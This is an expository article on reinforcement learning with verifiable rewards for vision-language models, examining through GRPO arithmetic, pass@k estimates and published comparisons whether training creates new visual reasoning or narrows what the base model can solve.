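# Does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards create new visual reasoning, or only reweight what the base model already does?

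## How vision-language models are trained on answers that can be checked

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It can answer questions about a photograph, chart or geometry figure, often after writing several lines of working. Developers now commonly finish training these models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model generates several responses to a question, a program compares each final answer with a known one, and training makes the responses with correct answers more likely. Scores on visual mathematics and science tests rise afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR enables the model to produce solutions that it could not produce before, or only increases how often it produces solutions that it already reached occasionally.

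### The three parts of the model

Most vision-language models join three networks. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format in which the language model represents tokens, the words and word fragments of its text. The language model then generates the answer one token at a time. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the arrangement as

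p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q is the question and a is the answer. Z is the sequence of projected image vectors, and emb(q) is the sequence of vectors for the question's tokens. The language model f takes the two sequences concatenated and processes the image vectors the same way as word vectors.

The language model is by far the largest part. Lee and colleagues used a projector of 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of 400 million to a text-only language model of 743 billion. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models that pair encoders of 300 or 400 million parameters with language models of 2 to 235 billion. The Qwen3-VL projector also compresses the image by merging each two-by-two block of patch features into a single token, while side connections carry features from intermediate encoder layers into the first three layers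 of the language model. Later reasoning cannot use visual detail lost in these steps.

### What reasoning over an image looks like

A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its final answer. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives an example from a 7-billion-parameter model made by the electronics company Xiaomi. The model is shown a picture of a physics exercise in which a uniform beam, hinged at one end, carries a block and is held up by a slanting wire. The task is to find the tension in the wire. The model first writes down the details from the picture. The beam weighs 425 newtons and is 8.4 metres long, the block at its far end weighs 720 newtons, and the wire meets the beam 3.4 metres from the hinge, at 23 degrees. The model then balances the turning forces about the hinge. The beam contributes 425 × 4.2 = 1,785 newton-metres and the block 720 × 8.4 = 6,048,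 for a total of 7,833. The wire must supply the same amount in the other direction, so T × sin 23° × 3.4 = 7,833, and the tension T is about 5,900 newtons.

Some of these steps report what the picture shows, and others draw inferences from that report. *Beyond Where to Look* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalises this split by treating the probability of a response as the probability of the description, given the image and the question, times the probability of the reasoning, given the description and the question. This is a simplification, since real responses interleave the two and the language model can draw on the image tokens at every step. But it separates errors in description, such as misreading the 3.4, from errors in reasoning, such as using the wrong torque equation. Either kind makes the answer wrong.

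### The order of training

According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers usually train vision-language models by first pretraining the vision encoder, then aligning the projector with an already trained language model, then tuning all the parts on supervised examples of instructions and answers, and finally applying reinforcement learning.

The early stages of training use nearly all of the data. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, text recognition and similar material. They then trained every part of the model on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens, which already included questions about images and problems from science and mathematics. They followed this with supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought, then distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of stronger teachers, and finally reinforcement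 learning. *LoopVL* (2026) follows the same general order, with 16.81 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning and 6 million for reinforcement learning. Token counts are a poor guide to the influence of reinforcement learning, though, because in that stage the model learns mainly from text it generates itself.

In standard RLVR, the model learns only from its own attempts, which is why some people doubt that reinforcement learning adds new solutions. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from outside the model, so it can show the model a solution it would never have written.

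### Rewards from a checker

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifiable reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to raise its average reward over a set of questions. In the visual version that Lu and colleagues describe, the model receives an image and a question, writes its reasoning between two markers and puts its final answer in a box. A program compares the boxed answer with the stored answer, but nothing checks the reasoning.

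The choice of questions also matters. Xiaomi's developers assembled 80,000 visual problems for MiMo-VL. They rewrote multiple-choice questions whose answers were numbers or symbols so that the model had to supply the answer itself. They dropped problems that advanced models could not solve, problems that MiMo-VL solved in more than 90% of its attempts, and problems that a model could solve without the picture. The last filter matters because models can often answer visual questions from the text alone. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, the large model of Lee and colleagues scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, compared with 12.2% for random guessing.

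Some verifiable rewards allow partial credit. When the model must draw a box around an object, MiMo-VL's reward depends on how well the predicted box matches the true one. Lee and colleagues gave half of the reward for a correct answer and half for reasoning that was present and properly formatted.

### One GRPO update, with numbers

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only math problems. GRPO compares several answers to the same question with one another, whereas older methods train a second network to estimate how good an answer is.

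Suppose that the model answers a geometry question eight times and gets it right once. The rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s. Their mean is 1/8 = 0.125, and their standard deviation is √(1 × 7)/8, or about 0.331. Each answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

The correct answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer with a weight of 2.65 and lowers the probability of the tokens in each wrong answer with a weight of 0.38.

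A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. Each correct answer would receive +1 if four of the eight answers were correct, but only +0.38 if seven were. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that under a right-or-wrong reward, the whole update for a question equals the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by a contrast between the correct and incorrect answers. The standard deviation peaks at 0.5, when half the answers are correct, and is still 0.331 when only one in eight is.

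Other terms limit how far the model can move at once. One of them, clipping, particularly affects rare solutions. *DAPO* (2025) calculates that, at the common setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the update stops pushing it, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. Clipping therefore favours continuations that are already frequent, so *DAPO*, a study of text models, raises the upper limit to give unlikely tokens more room. Many runs also penalise drift from a reference model, though DAPO and MiMo-VL do not.

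Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *DyCo-RL* (2026) criticizes this because a token that reads a value from the image gets the same signal as one that derives a conclusion from the preceding text. If the model had misread the 3.4 metres in the beam problem but then applied the torque equation correctly, training would have penalized the correct steps as much as the misreading. Conversely, a response that reaches the correct answer through a spurious association or a hint in the question's wording gets full reward for all of its steps.

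### Groups in which every answer is wrong

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Eight correct answers also contribute nothing. Some variants of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation, but Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Groups Split* that this does not create an advantage when all the rewards are identical. Partial credit can create one by making the rewards differ. Under the scheme of Lee and colleagues, a group of wrong answers still yields a signal if only some are well formatted, though the model learns the format from it.

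How often this happens depends on the model's own success rate. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and let G be the number of independent attempts in a group. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches anything under a right-or-wrong reward, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.01 and G = 8, this comes to 7.7%. The table also covers other success rates and two larger group sizes. Lee and colleagues sampled 8 answers per question, DAPO used 16 and DeepSeekMath used 64.

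| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Groups without a signal are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that in a language-model run with groups of 16, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% at the end. Ellison and colleagues trained two models on the same text mathematics problems with groups of eight. Over the run, 45.8% of groups were mixed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model, so the larger model got more usable signal from the same questions. These rates come from text and will differ for images, but the formula is the same.

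The base model's success rate thus determines which questions it can learn from at first. This makes it somewhat more plausible that training only reweights existing solutions, but does not prove it, because all questions share one set of parameters and progress on one can carry over to another. Ellison and colleagues trained briefly on 512 problems from a pool of 17,398 and tested the whole pool before and after. Some problems with success rates near zero moved into the range where a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, although each test made only four attempts per problem and so could not reliably distinguish a rate of zero from a low one. Repetition also helps. A problem with p = 0.01 that appears eight times in groups of eight gets 64 attempts, which gives a 47% chance of at least one success even if the model does not improve in the meantime.

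### One geometry problem, and which model is the base

Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with figures. On a problem like these, the model might fail all eight attempts before training and succeed in all eight afterward. The solution might depend on inferring that two sides of a triangle are equal because they are radii of the same circle. If the base model made this inference in one attempt out of a hundred, it would still fail eight times in a row 92% of the time, and training would have turned a rare solution into the usual one. If the base model never made the inference, training would have produced it.

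Benchmark accuracy usually reflects one attempt per problem, and it rises by the same amount whether training reweights existing reasoning or creates new reasoning. Yue and colleagues picture reweighting as a tree of reasoning paths in which training makes some existing branches more likely and others less likely, but adds none. *DeepSeekMath* had already tentatively explained its own gains on text problems in this way. Telling the two possibilities apart requires sampling the base model many more times and counting the problems it solves at least once, a measure called pass@k.

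The comparison also requires deciding which model counts as the base. In work on text, the term often refers to a model fresh from pretraining, and Yue and colleagues used such models as the starting point for their mathematics comparisons. For images, they started from an instruction-tuned model. They explain that open-source visual projects typically do this because applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model is unstable and less effective in visual work. *Vision-G1* (2025) also uses the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL as its reference model. By contrast, LoopVL-Base is the name of a model that has not yet gone through supervised fine-tuning, and Xiaomi's developers count a long stage of supervised fine-tuning as the last part of pretraining.

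The choice affects how much of the improvement is attributed to reinforcement learning. MiMo-VL gained 16 points on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science problems, in that last supervised stage, which added large amounts of long written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then left the OlympiadBench score unchanged at 59.4 and raised the score on MathVision, a test of mathematics with figures, from 57.9 to 60.4. Someone who compared the final model with the one before the supervised stage would credit reinforcement learning with a large gain that came from imitation.

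A comparison can also err in the other direction, by making an existing ability look new. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their projector on examples whose reasoning sections were empty, and the combined model largely stopped reasoning before it answered. Reinforcement learning restored the reasoning. The language model's parameters had stayed frozen throughout, so it already had the ability, but compared with the fine-tuned checkpoint the reasoning would have looked new. Isolating the effect of a reinforcement learning run requires using the exact checkpoint where the run starts as the base model. A solution found among that checkpoint's samples may still have come from pretraining, human-written examples or a stronger teacher.

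## What would count as new reasoning, and what repeated sampling can show

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The measure comes from research on programming. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Yue and colleagues later applied pass@k to mathematics and images and treated its value at large k as the boundary of what a model can solve.

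### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. But p is unknown, and drawing just k answers and looking for a success gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew a larger number of answers, n, counted the correct ones, c, and estimated pass@k for the problem as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

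Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the sample are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

If one of ten answers is correct and k is 5, the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5, because a random half of the sample contains the correct answer half the time. Putting the observed success rate of 0.1 into the first formula gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41. This shortcut is too low on average because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

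The better estimator removes this bias but leaves some noise. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. At that k, each problem scores 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise. "Never solved" always means never solved within a stated number of samples. A problem with no correct answer in 256 samples could still have a success rate as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. With 8,192 samples, the limit drops to 0.04%.

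### Four meanings of "new"

People who say training produced new reasoning may mean any of four things. The trained model may solve a problem the base model never solved within the sampling budget. A rare solution may become common. A visual operation, such as reading a value off an axis, may become reliable and carry over to unfamiliar images. Or the model may combine operations it already had in a way it never did before.

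A result can meet one of these standards and fail another. Training can make rare solutions common without increasing coverage, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found for text models on hard graph-colouring puzzles. The base model solved 12% of the puzzles in one attempt and the trained model 96%, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts per puzzle.

The same improvement in a visual skill can extend coverage on long questions but not on short ones. For example, a model might read each bar of a chart correctly 60% of the time before training and 95% afterwards, on charts of every kind. Its success rate on a question that needs five independent readings would rise from 8% (0.6^5) to 77%. The base model would almost certainly solve that question within 256 attempts, so the trained model gains no coverage there, although it has acquired a reliable and general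 skill. On a question that needs twenty readings, the success rate would rise from about 0.004% to 36%. The base model has less than a 1% chance of solving that question in 256 attempts, so it would probably appear as a newly solved problem.

Coverage can also grow without any change in reasoning. If the base model works out the right answer but never puts it in the box that the checker reads, training it to use the box will make those problems count as solved. Conversely, a new combination of reasoning steps may leave coverage unchanged. A geometry problem might require drawing an extra line and then comparing similar triangles, two steps that the base model takes in other problems but never together. A trained model that combines them has done something new, but if the answer is 30 degrees, the base model may already have guessed it, in which case the problem already counted as solved.

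Pass@k directly measures coverage and, at k = 1, frequency. Testing whether a visual skill transfers requires new images that need the same operation, and testing for new combinations requires problems that combine operations the base model can perform separately.

### Two curves that cross

A hypothetical benchmark has three problems, one each about an angle, an area and a chart. The base model solves them with probabilities 0.5, 0.05 and 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.4 and 0.

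| Attempts k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The trained model leads up to k = 20 and trails from k = 21. Its curve flattens at two thirds because it never solves the chart problem, however many attempts it gets. The base model's curve keeps rising because it occasionally solves the area and chart problems, so more attempts make a success on each more likely.

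The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer, because it is more than twice as accurate, but the base model is better for someone who can easily check answers and make 256 attempts. Measured results can show the same pattern. On a leg-counting task, Wu and colleagues found that the trained model was right in 28% of single attempts and the base model in 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% of the questions and the trained model 30%.

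The crossing shows that the trained model lost the ability to solve some problems, but it may also have learned to solve others. A benchmark average could fall in the same way if training had added one problem to the set the model can solve and removed two.

### The argument that training can only reweight

A short derivation explains why many researchers expect reweighting. It applies to runs that penalise drift from the base model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer. Write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of producing answer y to a given question, π(y) for the new probability, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then aims to maximise

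Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β − λ = 0

Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times a factor that depends only on its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. As with any Bayesian prior, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, however large its reward.

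Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the case in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the base model's success rate is p, the new rate is

p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

Training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). The probabilities of all correct answers rise by the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. This would be pure reweighting, since training would add no new solutions and remove no correct ones.

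Without the KL penalty, the objective no longer has a single solution. Dymetman points out that a model that always repeats one memorised correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of correct answers. But a related limit remains, because the model receives rewards only for answers it samples. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining guides this sampling so strongly that answers unlike the base model's usual ones are rare and mostly nonsensical, so training has little chance to reward a useful one.

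### Where the argument stops applying

The condition "starts at zero" almost never holds exactly. A language model uses the softmax function to turn its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, and softmax never outputs exactly zero because it uses exponentials. Wu and colleagues note that every finite response the generation rules permit has some positive probability. In principle, the formula can raise the probability of any such response. With β at about 0.036, it raises a success rate of one in a trillion to one half. In practice, the obstacle is sampling, since no training run will draw a trillion answers to one question.

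This makes the line between creating and reweighting partly a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so they base their argument on budgets of 128 to 1,024 samples. They also used a top-p setting of 0.95, which at each step keeps the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability and discards the rest. A solution that needs a discarded token cannot appear, however many samples are drawn, even though the model itself gives it a positive probability.

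The derivation is also limited because it treats each question separately, as if training could change the answers to one without affecting the others. At the exact optimum with β = 0.2, the odds of success rise 148-fold, and the success rates in the three-problem benchmark become 0.99 for the angle, 0.89 for the area and 0.75 for the chart. The optimal model would therefore solve the chart problem most of the time, whereas training in the example left it unsolved. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, concludes that falling scores at high k must come from how training approximates the optimum.

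Zhou attributes the loss of rare solutions to small groups and shared parameters. At a success rate of 0.02, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so give GRPO no signal. Updates from easier questions still change the parameters that all questions share, and they make the model's output more uniform. The model may therefore stop producing a rare solution before training has rewarded it often enough. This explanation is more useful than the paper's measurements, which are inconsistent because they list 654 lost problems among those with rare successes but only 201 among all problems. Shared parameters can also help, for instance if practice on easy charts improves the reading of hard ones.

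Dymetman emphasises another gap between theory and practice, which is that a real model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution and can then score best by concentrating on a few correct answers. In a miniature model with 27 possible outputs, nine of them correct, training with a weak KL penalty put 97% of the probability on a single correct output. This explains how training reduces the variety of solutions to one problem. It does not by itself explain why a trained model fails problems that the base model could solve, because a model that always gives the same correct answer to a question has a perfect pass@k on it. For that to happen, the narrowing would have to spread to other questions through the shared parameters.

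A KL penalty does not always protect coverage in practice either. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to a training run on text mathematics, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

### Lucky answers, temperature and prompts

Correct guesses count toward pass@k, and guessing is more likely to succeed as k grows. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin gets 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%, at pass@4. The table gives the score from uniform random guessing for questions with different numbers of possible answers.

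| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 68% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 23% |

Visual benchmarks are especially vulnerable to guessing, because many of their questions offer a few options or ask for a small count or a common angle. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the multiple-choice questions from their visual tests. Even on the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing scores 64% at k = 1,024.

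Guessing can help the base model more than the trained model. A base model that spreads its guesses over ten plausible angles will almost certainly hit the right one within 256 attempts, while a trained model that always guesses 45 degrees will be wrong all 256 times unless the answer is 45. The base model could therefore overtake the trained model at high k on such questions even if neither could solve any of them without guessing.

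The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. If one token has a 10% probability and the only alternative has 90%, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the first token's probability to 2.5%. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a more varied set of samples is more likely to include a success. Comparing two models at the same temperature may therefore favour one of them. Yue and colleagues checked this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's at high k, so lost randomness accounts for only part of the gap.

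Prompts and answer formats also affect scores. Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained models the prompt used in training, without worked examples, and the base models often replied in the wrong format. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) relaxed the checker to accept a correct answer in any box in the response, and the base model's scores rose on every benchmark they used. They attribute part of the gain from short reinforcement learning runs to better presentation of answers rather than better reasoning.

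### Requiring a correct chain

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses lucky answers with CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only when both its chain of thought and its final answer are correct. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, but c is now the number of samples that pass both checks. If four of ten samples have the right answer but only one of those four has sound reasoning, pass@5 is 0.98 and CoT-Pass@5 is 0.5.

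They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a text model, with a version of it trained with DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew. On the chain-checked measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics questions unlike those in the training set.

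Checking by hand gave a more favourable picture of base models. Yue and colleagues read the chains behind correct answers to the hardest problems their models could solve in GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics dataset. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. On difficult AIME problems, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four. These samples are small and the models differ from those of Wen and colleagues, so the two studies do not settle how much of a base model's coverage on hard problems is luck.

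Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let q be the share of responses with a correct chain, a the chance that a correct chain leads to the right answer, and b the chance that a flawed one does. The average reward is qa + (1 − q)b. For large groups, the average GRPO advantage is

(1 − q)(a − b)/σ for correct chains, and −q(a − b)/σ for flawed ones

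where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as a exceeds b, training favours correct chains on average. The assumption can fail if the base model has absorbed a false association that happens to give right answers, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

Even when the assumption holds, the effect has a limit. Suppose q is 0.1, a is 1 and b is 0.2. Then 10% of all responses reach the correct answer by sound reasoning and 18% reach it by luck. GRPO gives both kinds the same advantage, +1.60, because the checker tests only the answer. If training removed every wrong answer and kept the rest in proportion, as the KL optimum does when β is small, about 36% of the chains would be sound. All the answers would then be right, so the reward could no longer distinguish sound chains from lucky ones. Something like this happened when Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training. After 180 steps,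 the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its correct responses still contained flawed reasoning.

The measure is reliable only if the judge grades the chains accurately. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge, had it check each chain several times, and compared strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts. A text-only judge of this kind would not be enough for visual problems. If the model being tested misreads an angle as 40 degrees and then reasons correctly from that value, a judge has to be able to read the figure to find the mistake.

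### Counting gains and losses separately

Suppose the three-problem benchmark also had a fourth problem, about counting objects, which the base model never solves and the trained model solves 10% of the time. Both models would then score 0.75 at pass@256, even though training added one problem to the set the model can solve and removed another.

Wu and colleagues therefore sort problems into four groups: those solved within the budget by both models, by only the trained model, by only the base model, and by neither. In one of their comparisons on a text benchmark, each model solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. The table gives some of their counts, along with those Chen, Zheng and colleagues obtained after 20 passes through a set of text mathematics problems.

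| Model and source | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2, text tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| OLMo-2 1B, text mathematics (Wu and colleagues) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B, visual mathematics (Wu and colleagues) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, text mathematics (Chen, Zheng and colleagues) | 559 | 38 | 152 | 227 |

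Losses outnumber gains in every row, but every row has some gains. The one vision-language model has three gains and four losses, which are too few to indicate a direction.

Some of these changes are noise. A problem with an unchanged success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of producing no correct answer in 256 samples from the base model, and a 54% chance of producing at least one in the next 256. It would then look newly solved. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate how likely such an accident is. If the success rate did not change and the two tests together produced c correct answers, the probability that all of them fall in the later test is

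C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This probability is 50% for one correct answer, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven. Of their 38 gained problems, 17 had at least two correct answers and only three had at least five. Of the 152 lost problems, 91 had at least two correct answers from the base model and 32 had at least five. If training had changed nothing, strong gains and strong losses would be about equally common, so the losses are clearly real. The three strong gains are much weaker evidence, because a few unlikely results should turn up among the 265 problems that the base model had failed to solve.

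### When a falling score hides a gain

Chen, Zheng and colleagues nevertheless argue that researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from falling scores at high k. If p is the chance that a single sample solves a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that increase. For k = 256, that multiplier is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is one in eight. Once a problem yields a correct answer in a training group of eight, its estimated pass@256 is already practically 1. Further training on it, which they call overtraining, can improve pass@1 but hardly pass@256, and it may narrow the model's output in ways that harm other problems.

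Their training run fits the account. The share of groups with seven or eight correct answers out of eight rose from 16% to 64%, so more of the training was on problems the model could already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most of the useful learning had happened early, and the later training mainly reduced coverage. A comparison that used only the final model would also have missed some temporary gains, because 70 previously unsolved problems had at least one correct answer after the second pass, compared with 38 at the end.

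The researchers then trained only on questions for which all eight answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, whereas training on questions with more successes lowered it. But eight wrong answers don't reliably show that the model can't solve a problem. If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still get all eight answers wrong 87% of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making rare solutions more common.

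The experiment also departs from standard GRPO, in which a group of all-wrong answers has no effect. Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave each wrong answer a negative reward, which pushed the model away from its failed attempts and towards other answers. Their full method, which concentrates on questions with few or no successes, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. Of the contest's 30 problems, the base model solved 16, their method solved 19 and GRPO solved 14. Each method had one training run. On the other three benchmarks, their method ended within half a percentage point of the base model at pass@256.

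## Evidence that training narrows what the model can solve

Most measurements of lost coverage come from text models. In the most often discussed experiment on images, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on Geometry3K in 2025. They then repeatedly sampled the base and trained models on two other benchmarks. MathVista mixes geometry with charts, tables and photographs, and MathVision draws on mathematics competitions.

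### A model trained on geometry

Yue and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions, which left 460 problems from MathVista and 114 from MathVision. As on text, the trained model solved more problems than the base model when both had few attempts, but fewer when both had many. The researchers conclude that the base model can solve a wider range of visual problems.

They also checked whether the base model was guessing. For each model, they took problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read every chain of thought that led to a correct answer. For both models, seven of the eight problems had at least one valid chain. This counts against the idea that luck explains most of the base model's coverage, but with only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 47% to nearly 100%. The check also covered problems that each model rarely solved,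 which may not be the problems that only the base model solved, and those are the ones needed to tell whether training lost anything.

The experiment also used only one starting model, one algorithm and one training set, which contains only geometry. A model trained only on geometry may get worse at reading charts even if reinforcement learning does not generally have this effect. It is also unclear how much the training depended on the figures. A run on a broad mixture of visual problems would be a fairer test of whether RLVR narrows coverage.

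### Whether a crossing is real

With only 114 MathVision problems, a gap of a few percentage points between the curves could be due to chance. Suppose that at the largest k, the base model alone solves eight problems and the trained model alone solves three. The base model then leads by 4.4 percentage points. But if either model were equally likely to be the only one to solve each of those eleven problems, a split at least this uneven would occur 23% of the time.

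*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) develops a stricter test for crossovers in text models. It subtracts the base model's pass@k from the trained model's on the same problems and puts a confidence band around the whole difference curve, rather than separate error bars at each k, because neighbouring points reuse the same samples and are therefore correlated. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some small k and entirely below zero at a larger one. Yang applied the test to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. At the usual limits on answer length, one model narrowly passed, and none passed after a correction for testing nine models.

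The length limit was part of the problem. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its answers and the version trained from it in 12%, and the base model did not overtake the trained one as the number of attempts grew. At 32,000 tokens, where truncation was much rarer, it clearly did. Yang then tested four trained models at the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while the test could not confirm any loss for the two with 7 billion.

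Some losses are real, but they are small. Yang traces them to 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved, which the trained model never solved. On those problems, the trained model still finished nearly all its answers but kept reaching the same wrong result, often the base model's most common mistake. Difficulty did not predict which problems the model would stop solving. For example, the base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

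On MathVision's 114 problems, a loss of 3% would be about three problems. Yang also shows that adding problems increases the statistical power of such a comparison much more than drawing more samples per problem. A larger set of open-ended visual questions would therefore be more informative than a longer curve on the existing sets.

### The supporting tests used text

Yue and colleagues carried out their other tests on text models, so these support the visual conclusion only if images behave the same way.

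The first test uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a response of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token | problem and preceding tokens))

Yue and colleagues had a base model and its trained version each write 16 responses to each of two problems from the 2024 AIME. They then measured the perplexity of both sets under the base model, which is lower when the base model gives the text a higher probability. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range of the base model's own, so they resembled what the base model was most likely to write. This result is expected if training only reweights what the base model already does.

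An average over tokens can hide a new step, though. In a 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.20, replacing one ordinary token with a decisive one to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity only to 1.22. If the base model reached that point 1,024 times, it would have about a 0.1% chance of taking that step even once. The test would be more informative on problems that the base model never solves, because that is where a new solution would have to appear.

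The second test compares which problems each model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. It may have guessed some of the other four. Programming offers better evidence because a program that passes every test is rarely a guess. On a stretch of 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, and both solved 19 of the same problems. This overlap supports the view that training mostly reweights existing abilities, but losing four problems and gaining one is too small a difference to establish narrowing.

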